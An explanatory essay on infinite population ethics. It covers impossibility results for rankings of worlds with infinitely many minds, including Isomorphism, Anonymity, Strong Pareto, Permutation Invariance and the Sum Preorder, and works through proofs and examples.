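We can apply this to the soccer team by setting each player's zero point at that player's original level. Everyone on team A is then at level 0 and everyone on team A′ is at level 1, so the teams become B and B″. The matching that seemed to show that A and A′ were equally good no longer exists. If zero points are only a convention, what Isomorphism implies in this case depends on which convention we choose.

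Welfare is different if zero marks a neutral life, as this discussion has assumed. There are then facts about whether two minds' lives are equally good and about the pattern of welfare levels. Lauwers and Vallentyne still think that utilitarians should care only about how much each mind gains or loses. But this is an ethical claim, and they can't support it by saying that the measuring scale is arbitrary, so a defender of Isomorphism could naturally object here.

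### One matching shows a tie, another an improvement

Lauwers and Vallentyne also try to explain why Isomorphism seems so reasonable in finite worlds and then fails in infinite ones. The soccer teams before and after training match in more than one way:

| Player after training | Partner before training | How the player after training compares |
|---|---|---|
| k | k + 1 | Same level |
| k | k | One unit higher |
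| k | k + 2 | One unit lower |

The first matching pairs players of equal talent. The second pairs each player after the training with their less talented earlier self. Lauwers and Vallentyne find it implausible that the teams are equally good when both kinds of matching exist. Finite teams can't have both, because the first would make their total talent equal and the second would make it different.

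The conflict requires a Dedekind-infinite population. Suppose every mind gains from a change, but some rule matches each mind's new level with the old level of a mind in the same population. Starting from any mind, the rule leads to its partner, then to the partner's partner, and so on. Each mind in this chain was originally better off than the one before it, so the chain never repeats a mind and must go on forever. The rule therefore matches the whole chain with the chain minus its first mind. In the soccer team, one such chain is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

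A defender of Isomorphism can point to the last row of the table and argue that if a matching that favours team A′ is evidence that A′ is better, then a matching that favours team A should be evidence that A is better. Since there are matchings in both directions, a tie might seem fair.

The answer must be that pairing each player or position with itself has a special status. Lauwers and Vallentyne accept a limited version of Isomorphism along these lines. They hold that two worlds are equally good if *every* matching that respects the structure of the locations, and pairs each location that exists in both worlds with itself, also pairs equal values, but they doubt that one such matching is enough. Jonsson reaches a similar view about matchings that favour one world. A finite population is better than another of the same size if the two can be matched so that someone in the first is better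 off than their partner and nobody in the first is worse off. In infinite worlds, he thinks, the matching must also pair people whom it makes moral sense to compare.

He illustrates this with an example from Vallentyne. Two worlds have countably infinite populations, with everyone in the first at level 1 and everyone in the second at level 2. Each person in the first can be paired with a person in the second. But the first world might contain everyone from the second, plus a hundred clones of each, so it is far from obvious that the second is better. An arbitrary matching doesn't show these extra people because it ignores who is who.

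### A population and its proper part

The soccer argument compares teams with the same locations, but in the Dedekind case one population contains everyone in the other and also someone else. Lauwers and Vallentyne discuss this case only in a footnote. They imagine two worlds with one unit of value at each location, where the second world has every location in the first and others too. If the locations have no natural structure, the worlds are isomorphic, so Isomorphism implies that they are equally good. Lauwers and Vallentyne find this quite implausible for an additive theory, because the second world has all the value of the first "plus much more".

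This appeals to the part-whole principle, with value in place of size. It supports the view that the full world is better than the world without mind 1, but it does not follow from Theorem 1. All the theorem's principles except transitivity and Sum apply only to worlds with the same locations. Lauwers and Vallentyne therefore restrict Isomorphism to such worlds for the rest of their argument.

We could try to treat the two cases alike by giving mind 1 a level of 0 in the world where it doesn't exist. The worlds would then have the same locations and differ by one unit at mind 1, so Zero Independence and Sum would imply that the full world is better. But this makes the further ethical assumption that never existing is equivalent to having a neutral life. It also changes the pattern, because one world now has a location at 0 and the other has none. If infinitely many other possible minds exist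 in neither world and we give them all a level of 0, the patterns match again and Isomorphism implies a tie.

Hamkins and Montero (2000) can reply to the footnote without saying that additions make a world worse. In *Utilitarianism in Infinite Worlds*, they state a Subworld Principle, which holds that adding locations with non-negative value to a world results in a world that is *at least as good*. This fits with Isomorphism, because the full world can be at least as good as the world without mind 1 when the two are equally good. They compare a similar case to extra money that makes you no poorer but no richer. The adding claim, by contrast, requires that a good extra life always makes the world better.

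### Can a defender of Isomorphism reject Zero Independence?

Lauwers and Vallentyne concede that someone can consistently deny their claim that Zero Independence is more plausible than Isomorphism. A simple ranking shows what such a position could look like. Take worlds with the same infinite population of minds, and count U as at least as good as V if either of these holds:

- Some one-to-one matching pairs every mind in V with a mind in U that is at least as well off.
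- Both worlds have finite totals, and U's total is at least as great.

If we also extend the ranking to worlds linked by a chain of these comparisons, it satisfies Isomorphism, Loose Pareto, Sum and transitivity. It can't reverse the order of two worlds with finite totals, because a matching of the first kind exists between them only if U's total is at least as great as V's.

On this ranking, a world with everyone at level 2 is better than a world with everyone at level 1, and the beginners' team B improves when everyone gains a unit. Only team A does not improve. Climenhaga lists Hamkins and Montero among those who argue against the view that infinitely valuable worlds can be improved, but Isomorphism alone does not rule out every such improvement.

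The defender must then explain why the same training helps team B and not team A. The obvious explanation is that it changes team B's pattern but not team A's. On this view, the value of an improvement depends on the levels that people already have, which isn't true of an additive theory in finite worlds. The defender can reply that finite worlds always have totals, so comparing totals and comparing differences give the same answer there. We therefore can't use finite cases to decide which method to keep when totals don't exist. Isomorphism also holds for every finite world under an additive theory, so the defender can cite finite cases for it as easily as Lauwers and Vallentyne can cite them for Zero Independence.

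Every answer to this question requires giving up something that seemed safe. Fishkind, Hamkins and Montero (2002), in *New inconsistencies in infinite utilitarianism*, argue that several collections of natural utilitarian principles, all true in finite worlds, are inconsistent in infinite ones. Pareto principles also lead to problems. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, find a conflict between the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall and the principle that an option sure to turn out better is better. Jacob Nebel's *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues that rational people who want only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals must care about some individuals more than others. Someone drawn to Isomorphism by impartiality could see this as a reason not to start from what is better for each individual.

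Still, rejecting Zero Independence has strange results for individual lives. A reader of *Change the labels* imagined infinitely many people at level 0 and infinitely many at level 1, and asked whether moving one person from 0 to ½ would feel like an improvement. This changes the pattern, since nobody was at ½ before. But moving that person to 1 would restore the original pattern, so by Isomorphism the world would be exactly as good as before. The world with one person at ½ lies between these two, so by Loose Pareto and transitivity it is equally good too. If the person instead moves to level 2, the world is better according to the ranking above, because nobody was at level 2 before. The person's first unit of welfare therefore adds nothing to the value of the world while the second adds something, although the person gains just as much from each. This seems hard to accept for someone who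 began by adding up welfare.

The defender's best option may be to deny that we can identify the same mind in two different worlds. Climenhaga discusses the view, associated with Leibniz, that all of a person's properties, including relations to others, are essential to being that person. If that is right, a mind with a better life would be a different mind, and two different worlds could never contain the same minds. We could not then match each mind with itself to break the tie in the soccer case, and neither the adding claim nor the raising claim would ever apply. This defence would also apply to finite worlds, where it would mean that no mind could have had a better life than it did.

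## Can a ranking treat all minds alike and still register every improvement?

Isomorphism applies to any two worlds with the same pattern of welfare, even if different minds live in them. Someone who finds that too strong can accept a narrower principle, which economists call Anonymity. Under Anonymity, two worlds with the same minds are equally good if they differ only in who has which welfare level. Strong Pareto, the principle that a world gets better if some minds gain and none lose, seems just as hard to deny. Adding up welfare satisfies both principles in every finite population, but no ranking can satisfy both in an infinite population.

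### Shifting everyone by one

Suppose there is a mind for every whole number, including the negative ones. In World A, minds 0, 1, 2 and so on live at level 1, and the minds with negative numbers live at level 0. World B is the same except that mind 0 also lives at level 0.

| Mind | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| World B | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |

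Mind 0 is worse off in B than in A and nobody is better off, so A is better by Strong Pareto. But we can also get B from A by giving each mind's level to the next mind up. Mind 0 receives the 0 that mind −1 had, mind 1 receives the 1 that mind 0 had, and so on. Every level goes to exactly one mind and every mind receives exactly one level, so B is a rearrangement of A. Anonymity then implies that A and B are equally good, which contradicts the conclusion that A is better.

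*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) credits this result to Luc Van Liedekerke, who published it in 1995. The argument needs only two welfare levels, and it doesn't assume that we can compare every pair of worlds or add up welfare. Infinite soccer applies the same shift to a team whose players all have different talent levels. Everyone gains in that case, so Anonymity conflicts even with Weak Pareto.

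### Why the minds at level 0 matter

The group at level 1 in World A is Dedekind-infinite, since the rule n to n + 1 matches it with the group at level 1 in World B. The argument must also match the minds at level 0 in the two worlds, because Anonymity is about rearrangements of the whole population.

Suppose the negatively numbered minds don't exist. Then everyone in A is at level 1, while B has mind 0 at level 0 and everyone else at level 1. The minds at level 1 in A can still be paired one-to-one with those in B, but no rearrangement turns A into B, because nobody in A is at level 0. Adding five minds at level 0 to each population doesn't make a rearrangement possible, since A would have five minds at level 0 and B would have six.

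In general, the conflict arises only if the minds at level 0 in A match one-to-one with the minds at level 0 in B, who are the same minds plus mind 0. A finite group can't match a larger group that contains it, so the conflict requires infinitely many minds outside the favoured group as well as infinitely many inside it. The engineer's world meets this condition, so Anonymity implies, as Isomorphism did, that she doesn't make it better by raising a billion suffering minds to a higher level.

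### Allowing only finite rearrangements

The shift gives every mind a level that belonged to a different mind. In *Infinite utility and Van Liedekerke's impossibility*, Ng (1995) replied that neutrality should cover only rearrangements of finitely many positions, a weaker principle that economists call Finite Anonymity. Under it, swapping two minds' levels, or shuffling a billion, leaves a world exactly as good. This principle can't produce the contradiction above, because a finite shuffle preserves the total welfare of the minds it affects and so can't raise some without lowering others.

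Most of this research is about endless sequences of generations, but the mathematics is the same for numbered minds. The research goes back to the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments arises "merely from the weakness of the imagination". In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) recounts how economists then looked for a ranking without such discounting. In 1965 Peter Diamond showed that no complete ranking satisfies Finite Anonymity, Strong Pareto and a continuity condition. Roughly, continuity means that if one world is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change to everyone's welfare.

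In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and required only a numerical measure, which assigns each world a real number and gives better worlds higher numbers. They proved that no such measure satisfies both Finite Anonymity and Strong Pareto if there are enough possible welfare levels. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) survey such results in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* and list two levels as enough.

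We can prove the two-level case by labelling each mind with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every such fraction.

1. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let World p have level 1 for minds with labels below p and level 0 for everyone else. Let World p⁺ be the same world with one more mind raised to level 1.
2. By Strong Pareto, World p⁺ has a higher score than World p, so there is a gap between their scores.
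3. Take any q greater than p. Infinitely many labels lie between p and q. By Finite Anonymity, we can move the extra 1 in World p⁺ to a mind with one of these labels without changing the score.
4. Everyone at level 1 in the resulting world is also at level 1 in World q, where infinitely many others are too. So World q has a higher score than World p⁺, and the gap for p lies entirely below the gap for q.
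5. Every gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps overlap. So there must be at least as many fractions as there are real numbers between 0 and 1. Cantor proved that there are not.

### Rankings that exist but have no description

A ranking can exist without a numerical measure. For example, we can rank pairs of real numbers by the first number and use the second only to break ties. No assignment of a single real number to each pair reproduces this ranking.

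In *Equity Among Generations* (1980), Svensson proved that some complete rankings satisfy both Finite Anonymity and Strong Pareto. As Zame explains it, the proof first ranks U above V whenever some finite rearrangement of U is better than V by Strong Pareto. This ranking has no cycles, but it leaves many pairs unranked. By a lemma that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930, some complete ranking extends it. We can think of extending the ranking as settling one unranked pair, adding whatever follows by transitivity, and repeating until every pair is ranked. But there are too many pairs to put in an ordinary list and no rule for settling them all, so the proof relies on the axiom of choice.

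In *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, Lauwers (2009) describes another method, which compares the total welfare of the first n minds for every n. Suppose the welfare levels in one world are 1, 0, 0, 1, repeating forever, and those in another are 0, 1, 1, 0, repeating forever. The first world is ahead when n is 1, 5, 9 and so on, behind when n is 3, 7, 11 and so on, and tied when n is even. To rank the worlds, we must choose which of these three sets of numbers is decisive, and make all such choices consistently. A *free ultrafilter* does this for every set of whole numbers. The axiom of choice implies that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can construct one.

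Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that every complete ranking of this kind has the same defect, and Zame confirmed it. Suppose we generate two worlds by flipping a fair coin for each mind to decide whether it lives at level 0 or 1. Zame showed that, under any such ranking, the chance that the first world is at least as good as the second has no defined value.

To see why, suppose it did have one. By the Hewitt–Savage law, an event that no finite reshuffling can affect has probability 0 or 1. "The first world is better" and "the second world is better" are both such events. They are equally likely and can't both be certain, so each has probability 0. Two random worlds therefore almost always tie, so some world Z must tie with almost every other.

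If we now flip mind 1's level in every world that ties with Z, each of those worlds becomes better or worse by Strong Pareto, so none of them still ties with Z. But flipping a fair coin over doesn't change any probabilities, so the flipped worlds also make up almost all worlds. Almost every world would then both tie with Z and not tie with Z, which is impossible.

When welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, Zame needs only Weak Pareto. He infers that if we replace the axiom of choice with *dependent choice*, the usual axioms of set theory aren't enough to prove or disprove that these rankings exist. Dependent choice is a weaker axiom that allows an endless sequence of choices, each of which can depend on the one before, and is enough for most of classical analysis. Even with the full axiom of choice, we can't prove that any particular ranking definable in set theory satisfies both principles.

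Zame also claimed, incorrectly, that any ranking with Finite Anonymity must leave almost all pairs of worlds without a strict ranking. The forum post *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* repeats this claim. Greinecker and Nielsen show in a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, that some complete rankings satisfy Finite Anonymity and Strong Pareto and rank almost every pair strictly. Zame's reasoning works only if the relevant probabilities exist. His other theorems still hold because their proofs assume these probabilities exist in order to derive a contradiction.

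Lauwers proved a similar result with only two welfare levels and a Pareto condition that applies when infinitely many minds gain. He uses any infinite increasing list of numbers to divide the numbered minds into blocks. The minds in the odd-numbered blocks live at level 1 in one world, and those in the even-numbered blocks do in the other. The ranking must place one world above the other or rank them equally.

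If the even blocks win, deleting the first number from the list makes the blocks trade places, so the odd blocks win. Lauwers uses other deletions for the remaining cases. Every list therefore contains a shorter but still endless list that gives the opposite answer to whether the even blocks win. Set theorists call a collection of lists with this property *non-Ramsey*, and its existence also depends on the axiom of choice. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) shows that complete rankings with Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity require a stronger form of that axiom than non-Ramsey sets do.

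Lauwers borrows an image from the mathematician Hermann Weyl and compares the ranking to a treasure that exists but that nobody will find. A philosopher could reply that facts about which worlds are better needn't be describable. That seems right, but Svensson's method lets us settle some of the open pairs either way, so many different complete rankings satisfy the two principles. Knowing that these rankings exist doesn't help someone who has to choose between two worlds.

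### Permutation Invariance

Finite Anonymity also seems too weak to capture impartiality. It allows a ranking to depend on the order in which we number the minds, as the ultrafilter method's ranking does, even though minds have no natural order.

A reader of *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* imagined standing in a line of people that extends infinitely to the left and right. Turning around reverses their order, which is an infinite rearrangement but seems morally irrelevant. Another reader replied that turning around only relabels the people, and that a ranking should ignore a relabelling if we apply it to both of the worlds we are comparing.

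This is the idea behind Permutation Invariance, which requires only that two worlds keep their ranking when we rearrange both in the same way. If we shift World A and World B by one, A turns into B, and B turns into a World C where minds 2, 3, 4 and so on live at level 1. Since A is better than B, Permutation Invariance implies that B is better than C, which Strong Pareto also implies.

Anonymity implies Permutation Invariance, because if every world is as good as its rearrangements, rearranging two worlds can't affect how they compare. But neither Permutation Invariance nor Finite Anonymity implies the other. For example, a ranking that compares worlds only by Strong Pareto satisfies Permutation Invariance but violates Finite Anonymity, because it leaves a world unranked against the same world with two minds' levels swapped.

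### Why the ranking must have gaps

Permutation Invariance is compatible with Strong Pareto, but no complete ranking satisfies both. Goodman and Lederman attribute this result to Askell and give a short proof. We can follow it with minds 1, 2, 3 and so on in three worlds:

| Mind | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even world | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Odd world | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
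| Trimmed world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

The trimmed world is the even world with mind 2 lowered to level 0, so the even world is better by Strong Pareto. A complete ranking must also compare the even world with the odd world, and there are three possibilities.

- **The even world is better.** Swap mind 1 with mind 2, mind 3 with mind 4, and so on. This turns the even world into the odd world and the odd world into the even world. By Permutation Invariance, the odd world is then better, which is a contradiction.
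- **The odd world is better.** The same swap gives the opposite contradiction.
- **They are equally good.** Then the odd world is better than the trimmed world, because the even world is. Now leave mind 2 alone and swap mind 1 with mind 4, mind 3 with mind 6, mind 5 with mind 8, and so on. This exchanges the odd world and the trimmed world. By Permutation Invariance, the trimmed world is then better than the odd world, which is again a contradiction.

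So the even and odd worlds are incomparable. The argument against a tie needs Dedekind's property, because the odd-numbered minds must match both the full set of even-numbered minds and that set without mind 2. With only ten minds, the five odd-numbered minds could not match both the five even-numbered minds and the four that remain without mind 2, so the two worlds could be called equally good without contradiction.

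Unlike the results of Zame and Lauwers, this proof also rules out a complete ranking that nobody can describe. So every ranking Svensson showed to exist violates Permutation Invariance. A complete ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto must sometimes order two worlds differently after we rearrange both in the same way.

Two incomparable worlds can also remain incomparable when one is made slightly worse. If they were equally good, the unchanged world would then be better. The odd world, for example, is incomparable with both the even world and the trimmed world, even though the trimmed world is worse than the even world.

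Askell reaches the result from slightly different premises. She assumes that whether one world is at least as good as another depends only on their qualitative features, not on which individuals are in them. She also assumes that we can rearrange the populations of two worlds without changing the qualitative features of the pair. She uses these two assumptions together in place of Permutation Invariance.

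### Measures that register only widespread gains

Another approach keeps Anonymity and weakens Strong Pareto. In October 2026, Dubey and Laguzzi worked out when this allows a numerical measure. Their condition, *Almost Weak Pareto*, says that a world is better if nobody is worse off and all but finitely many minds are better off.

They proved that a measure satisfying this condition and Finite Anonymity exists exactly when the set of possible welfare levels has no subset with the same order as the integers …, −1, 0, 1, …. Such a measure exists if the set of levels is finite, or if it is 1, 2, 3 and so on, because any selection from these levels has a lowest member. No such measure exists if the levels are all the integers or any continuous range, however narrow. The range from 0 to 1, for example, contains the levels …, ⅛, ¼, ½, ¾, ⅞, …, which go on endlessly in both directions.

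When the test fails, complete rankings with these two properties still exist, by Svensson's theorem. But none has an explicit description, because Ram Sewak Dubey showed in 2011 that even Weak Pareto then leads to a non-Ramsey set. So if we can't write down a measure, we can't write down a complete ranking either.

Dubey and Laguzzi compare their result with earlier ones, all of which assume Finite Anonymity:

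| Who must gain before the measure has to rise, if nobody loses | Sets of two or more welfare levels that allow a measure |
|---|---|
| At least one mind | None |
| Infinitely many minds | None |
| A share of the numbered list that approaches 100% | Finite sets only |
| All but finitely many minds | Sets with no subset ordered like the integers |
| Every mind | Sets with no subset ordered like the integers |

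The third condition comes from *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020). The paper also shows that when there are infinitely many levels, no complete ranking that satisfies the condition has an explicit description.

When the levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, Dubey and Laguzzi's measure first compares how many minds two worlds have at level 1, and the world with fewer ranks higher. If both have the same finite number, the measure compares level 2, then level 3, and so on, until it finds a difference or reaches a level where both worlds have infinitely many minds. For example, suppose one world has three minds at level 1 and everyone else at level 2, while another has three minds at level 1, five at level 2 and everyone else at level 3. The second world ranks higher because it has five minds at level 2, while the first has infinitely many.

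Dubey and Laguzzi turn this ranking into numbers using a list of benchmarks. A world gets ½ for doing at least as well as the first benchmark, ¼ for the second, ⅛ for the third, and so on, and its score is the sum.

The measure always registers a gain to all but finitely many minds. Among the minds that gain, there is a lowest level that any of them reaches. Only finitely many minds are now below this level, because they all belong to the finite group that may not have gained. At least one more mind was below it before the change, so the number of minds below it has fallen.

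This measure satisfies full Anonymity, since it depends only on how many minds live at each level. But it gives extreme priority to the worst off, ranking a world with everyone at level 2 above a world with one mind at level 1 and everyone else at level 1,000,000. All worlds with infinitely many minds at level 1 tie, because the counting stops there. Lifting infinitely many minds out of level 1 therefore makes no difference if infinitely many others remain.

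### What to give up

No ranking can satisfy both Strong Pareto and full Anonymity. Hamkins and Montero's Isomorphism principle implies Anonymity, and they give up Strong Pareto and even Weak Pareto. Dubey and Laguzzi's measure shows that a ranking without Strong Pareto can sometimes still be complete and explicit. *A Complete and Strongly Anonymous Leximin Relation on Infinite Streams* takes a similar approach with leximin, a rule that compares the worst-off first and moves up the scale to break ties. Without Strong Pareto, the engineer can rescue a billion minds and harm no one, yet not make the world better.

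In a finite population, rearranging welfare levels can't make one mind worse off without making another better off, which is why treating the result as equally good looks fair. But when World A becomes World B, mind 0 loses and nobody gains. The usual reason for indifference is missing, so the case seems to be better evidence against full Anonymity than against Strong Pareto.

Ng and Svensson keep Strong Pareto and limit Anonymity to finite rearrangements. This allows a complete ranking, but nobody can write one down. In *Ordering infinite utility streams* (2009), Lauwers looks for a larger class of rearrangements that is still compatible with Pareto. For example, we could allow any reshuffling within successive blocks of a fixed length, which would make the even and odd worlds equally good. But the largest such classes again involve free ultrafilters, so nobody can describe them either.

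Discounting violates even Finite Anonymity. If each mind counts half as much as the one before it, a world's weighted total is finite whenever welfare has upper and lower bounds, and every improvement raises it. These totals give a complete ranking with an explicit formula. But if welfare must lie between 0 and 1, a world whose first three minds are at level 1 ranks above any world whose first three are at level 0, whatever happens to the infinitely many others. For digital minds without a natural order, how much each one's welfare counted would depend on an arbitrary numbering.

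Askell keeps Strong Pareto, replaces Anonymity with Permutation Invariance, and accepts that some worlds are incomparable, as do Goodman and Lederman. Giving up completeness alone wouldn't remove the contradiction between World A and World B, which doesn't depend on it. Goodman and Lederman treat incompleteness as a serious possibility but don't claim to have proved it. Askell argues that rejecting any of her other premises, including transitivity, would be worse, but she finds that incomparability creates serious puzzles about which acts are permissible, both for consequentialists and for their opponents. If one act leads to the even world and another to the odd world, the agent can neither choose the better outcome nor treat the two as equally good.

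## Which comparisons between infinite populations survive?

Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance force some pairs of worlds to be incomparable, but a ranking can leave more pairs incomparable than they require. Suppose a thousand minds live at level 1 in one world and everyone else is at level 0. In a second world, only one mind lives at level 1, and it isn't among the thousand. Strong Pareto alone can't rank the first world above the second. Goodman and Lederman therefore looked for the ranking that satisfies both principles and compares the most pairs. They assume that the same countably infinite population exists in both worlds and that its members have no natural order.

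### Counting the minds who differ

When there are only two welfare levels, 0 and 1, their answer is a counting rule. Let's say that a mind does well if it lives at level 1. To compare two worlds:

1. Set aside every mind that does well in both worlds.
2. Count the minds that do well only in the first world and the minds that do well only in the second.
3. The first world is at least as good as the second if its count is at least as large and the second world's count is finite.

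If the two counts are finite and equal, each world is at least as good as the other, so the worlds are equally good. If both counts are infinite, neither world is at least as good as the other, so the worlds are incomparable.

| First world compared with the second | Do well only in the first | Do well only in the second | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more mind does well | 1 | 0 | First is better | Someone gains and nobody loses |
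| Infinitely many more minds do well | ℵ₀ | 0 | First is better | Many gain and nobody loses |
| Infinitely many minds gain and a thousand lose | ℵ₀ | 1,000 | First is better | An infinite count exceeds any finite one |
| A thousand minds do well instead of another thousand | 1,000 | 1,000 | Equally good | The counts are finite and equal |
| The even-numbered minds do well instead of the odd-numbered ones | ℵ₀ | ℵ₀ | Incomparable | Neither count is finite |

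Strong Pareto already gives the first two verdicts, but not the third or fourth. Counting everyone who does well cannot give even the first, because ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀. The new rule avoids this problem by removing the infinitely many minds that do well either way and then comparing one mind with none.

The rule applies to any two levels, so it also favours the engineer's rescue of a billion suffering minds. It would still favour the rescue if half a billion other minds fell from level 1 to −1 as a result.

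### Why no ranking can compare more pairs

A ranking could go beyond the counting rule in two ways. It could compare two worlds when both counts are infinite, or favour the world with the smaller count. Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance rule out both.

If both counts are infinite, we can leave alone every mind whose level is the same in both worlds. The argument that the even and odd worlds are incomparable then applies to the other minds.

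In the other case, Ada is the only mind that does well in U but not in V, while Ben and Cleo do well in V but not in U. Suppose some ranking puts U at least as high as V. We then swap Ada's and Ben's levels in both worlds.

| World | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| U after the swap | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| V after the swap | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose U is at least as good as V. V is better than the swapped U, because Cleo gains and nobody loses. By Permutation Invariance, the swapped U is at least as good as the swapped V, which is better than the original U, again because of Cleo. Together, these comparisons would make U better than itself.

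The same argument works whenever the smaller count is finite. We swap each mind on the smaller side with a different mind on the larger side, which leaves at least one mind on the larger side to take Cleo's role. The argument fails when both counts are infinite, because the matching might leave nobody over. Dedekind's property therefore blocks the argument only when infinitely many minds do better in each world.

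Goodman and Lederman call the counting rule the *largest* ranking that satisfies the two principles, because it includes every comparison found in any other such ranking. They don't need to assume Finite Anonymity. If two worlds differ only by a swap between two minds, Permutation Invariance prevents either from being better, so the worlds must be equally good in any ranking that compares them.

### Adding up gains and losses

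The *Sum Preorder* extends the counting rule to more than two levels. For each mind, we subtract its level in the second world from its level in the first, and then add up the differences. The first world is at least as good if this sum is at least zero, possibly infinite, and doesn't depend on the order in which we add. When the only levels are 0 and 1, the two rules agree.

Lauwers and Vallentyne arrive at the same comparisons by adding up gains and losses separately. Let G be the total amount by which minds are better off in the first world, and L the total amount by which minds are worse off, with both written as positive amounts. There are four cases:

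| Total gains G | Total losses L | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | First is better if G is greater, second is better if L is greater, and they are equally good if G = L |
| Infinite | Finite | First is better |
| Finite | Infinite | Second is better |
| Infinite | Infinite | No verdict |

They divide this rule into two principles. Under *Differential Betterness*, the first world is better if G is greater than L. Under *Differential Indifference*, the worlds are equally good if G and L are finite and equal. Suppose everyone is at level 1. Mind 1 falls to 0, while mind 2 gains ½, mind 3 gains ¼, mind 4 gains ⅛, and so on. The gains add up to 1, the same as the loss, so the two worlds are equally good under Differential Indifference, even though both have infinite totals.

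The rule follows from the four principles that Lauwers and Vallentyne used against Isomorphism: transitivity, Sum, Loose Pareto and Zero Independence. To see why infinite gains always outweigh finite losses, suppose 1,000 minds lose one unit each and infinitely many others gain one unit each. By Sum, the loss of 1,000 units would be just as bad if it fell on 2,000 of the gainers instead, at half a unit each. But those 2,000 minds would still be half a unit ahead, the other gainers a full unit ahead, and nobody would be behind. By Strong Pareto, the change is therefore an improvement. Zero Independence makes this reasoning valid whatever levels the minds started at.

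The individual gains can be small. If infinitely many minds gain a thousandth of a unit each, this is an improvement under the rule even if a thousand others fall from level 100 to level −1,000,000. Total utilitarians accept that enough small gains can outweigh terrible losses in finite populations. Anyone who rejects that will reject this rule too.

Vallentyne and the philosopher Shelly Kagan had previously proposed a different test, SBI1 ("Strengthened Basic Idea One"), which compares the worlds' totals on finite groups of minds. The first world is better if, for some fixed amount k, we can enlarge any finite group until the first world's total is at least k higher and stays at least k higher however many more minds we add.

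Requiring the lead to be at least a fixed amount prevents a false verdict when the lead shrinks toward zero as the groups grow. Suppose that in one world mind 1 is at level 1 and everyone else is at 0, while in another the levels are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The first world leads on every finite group that includes mind 1, but both worlds total 1. Lauwers and Vallentyne prove that SBI1 and Differential Betterness are equivalent, and recommend the latter because it is easier to understand.

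Lauwers and Vallentyne also prove that their two principles are equivalent to a version of the *catching-up criterion* from economics. Under that criterion, one outcome is at least as good as another if, as the differences between them are added one at a time, the running total is at least zero in the long run. Since minds have no natural order, Lauwers and Vallentyne require this to hold in every order. If infinitely many minds gain a unit and infinitely many lose one, it holds in some orders but not in others, so the criterion doesn't rank the two outcomes.

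Lauwers and Vallentyne see this agreement between rules from different sources as indirect support for Zero Independence. But all these rules compare worlds only by how much each mind gains or loses. Someone who thinks the levels themselves also matter has no reason to be persuaded by the agreement.

When G and L are both infinite, the four principles don't determine which world is better, but this doesn't prove that the worlds are incomparable. Lauwers and Vallentyne use free ultrafilters to construct complete rankings that satisfy all four principles. For any such pair of worlds, some of these rankings put the first world higher and others put the second higher. No complete ranking can satisfy both Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance, so adding Permutation Invariance rules out all of these rankings.

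### What Quasi-Independence adds

With three welfare levels, Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance no longer make the Sum Preorder the largest ranking. Goodman and Lederman show this with two worlds like these:

| World | Odd-numbered minds | Even-numbered minds |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 1 |

The Sum Preorder doesn't rank High against Low, because the gains and losses are both infinite. But we could add the verdict that High is better, and the same verdict for every rearrangement of the pair, without violating either principle. These verdicts can't create a cycle, because any world that the Sum Preorder ranks equal to or below Low has only finitely many minds at level 2, so it can't be a rearrangement of High.

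Goodman and Lederman therefore add a third principle. We *blend* two worlds by giving each mind a weighted average of its levels in those worlds, using the same weights for everyone.

- **Quasi-Independence:** if U is at least as good as V, then a blend of U with any third world is at least as good as a blend of V with that world in the same proportions.

Their main theorem covers worlds that each contain only finitely many different welfare levels, which can be any real numbers. For such worlds, the Sum Preorder is the largest ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto, Permutation Invariance and Quasi-Independence.

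The proof blends rearranged copies of the worlds. We can use a simplified version to show that High and Low are incomparable. Suppose High is at least as good as Low.

1. Divide the minds into four infinite groups.
2. Rearrange both worlds so that group 1 takes the place of the odd-numbered minds and the other three groups together take the place of the even-numbered ones. This is possible because three countably infinite groups together still match one.
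3. Make three more copies of the pair in the same way, with group 2, group 3 and group 4 in the place of the odd-numbered minds. By Permutation Invariance, the copy of High is at least as good as the copy of Low each time.
4. Blend the four copies of High equally. Each mind is at level 2 in one copy and 0 in three, so everyone ends up at ½.
5. Blend the four copies of Low in the same way. Each mind is at 0 in one copy and 1 in three, so everyone ends up at ¾.
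6. By repeated use of Quasi-Independence, the world with everyone at ½ is at least as good as the world with everyone at ¾. This contradicts Strong Pareto.

If Low is at least as good as High, two copies of each world are enough for a contradiction. We blend each world equally with a version in which the odd-numbered and even-numbered minds trade places. Everyone is then at level 1 in the blend of High and at ½ in the blend of Low, which again contradicts Strong Pareto.

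Egalitarians have a good reason to reject Quasi-Independence. Suppose they think a world with Ada and Ben both at level 4 is better than one with Ada at 10 and Ben at 0, with everyone else unaffected. By Permutation Invariance, they must also think the equal world is better than one with Ada at 0 and Ben at 10. An equal blend of the two unequal worlds puts both minds at level 5. Quasi-Independence then implies that 4 each is at least as good as 5 each, which violates Strong Pareto.

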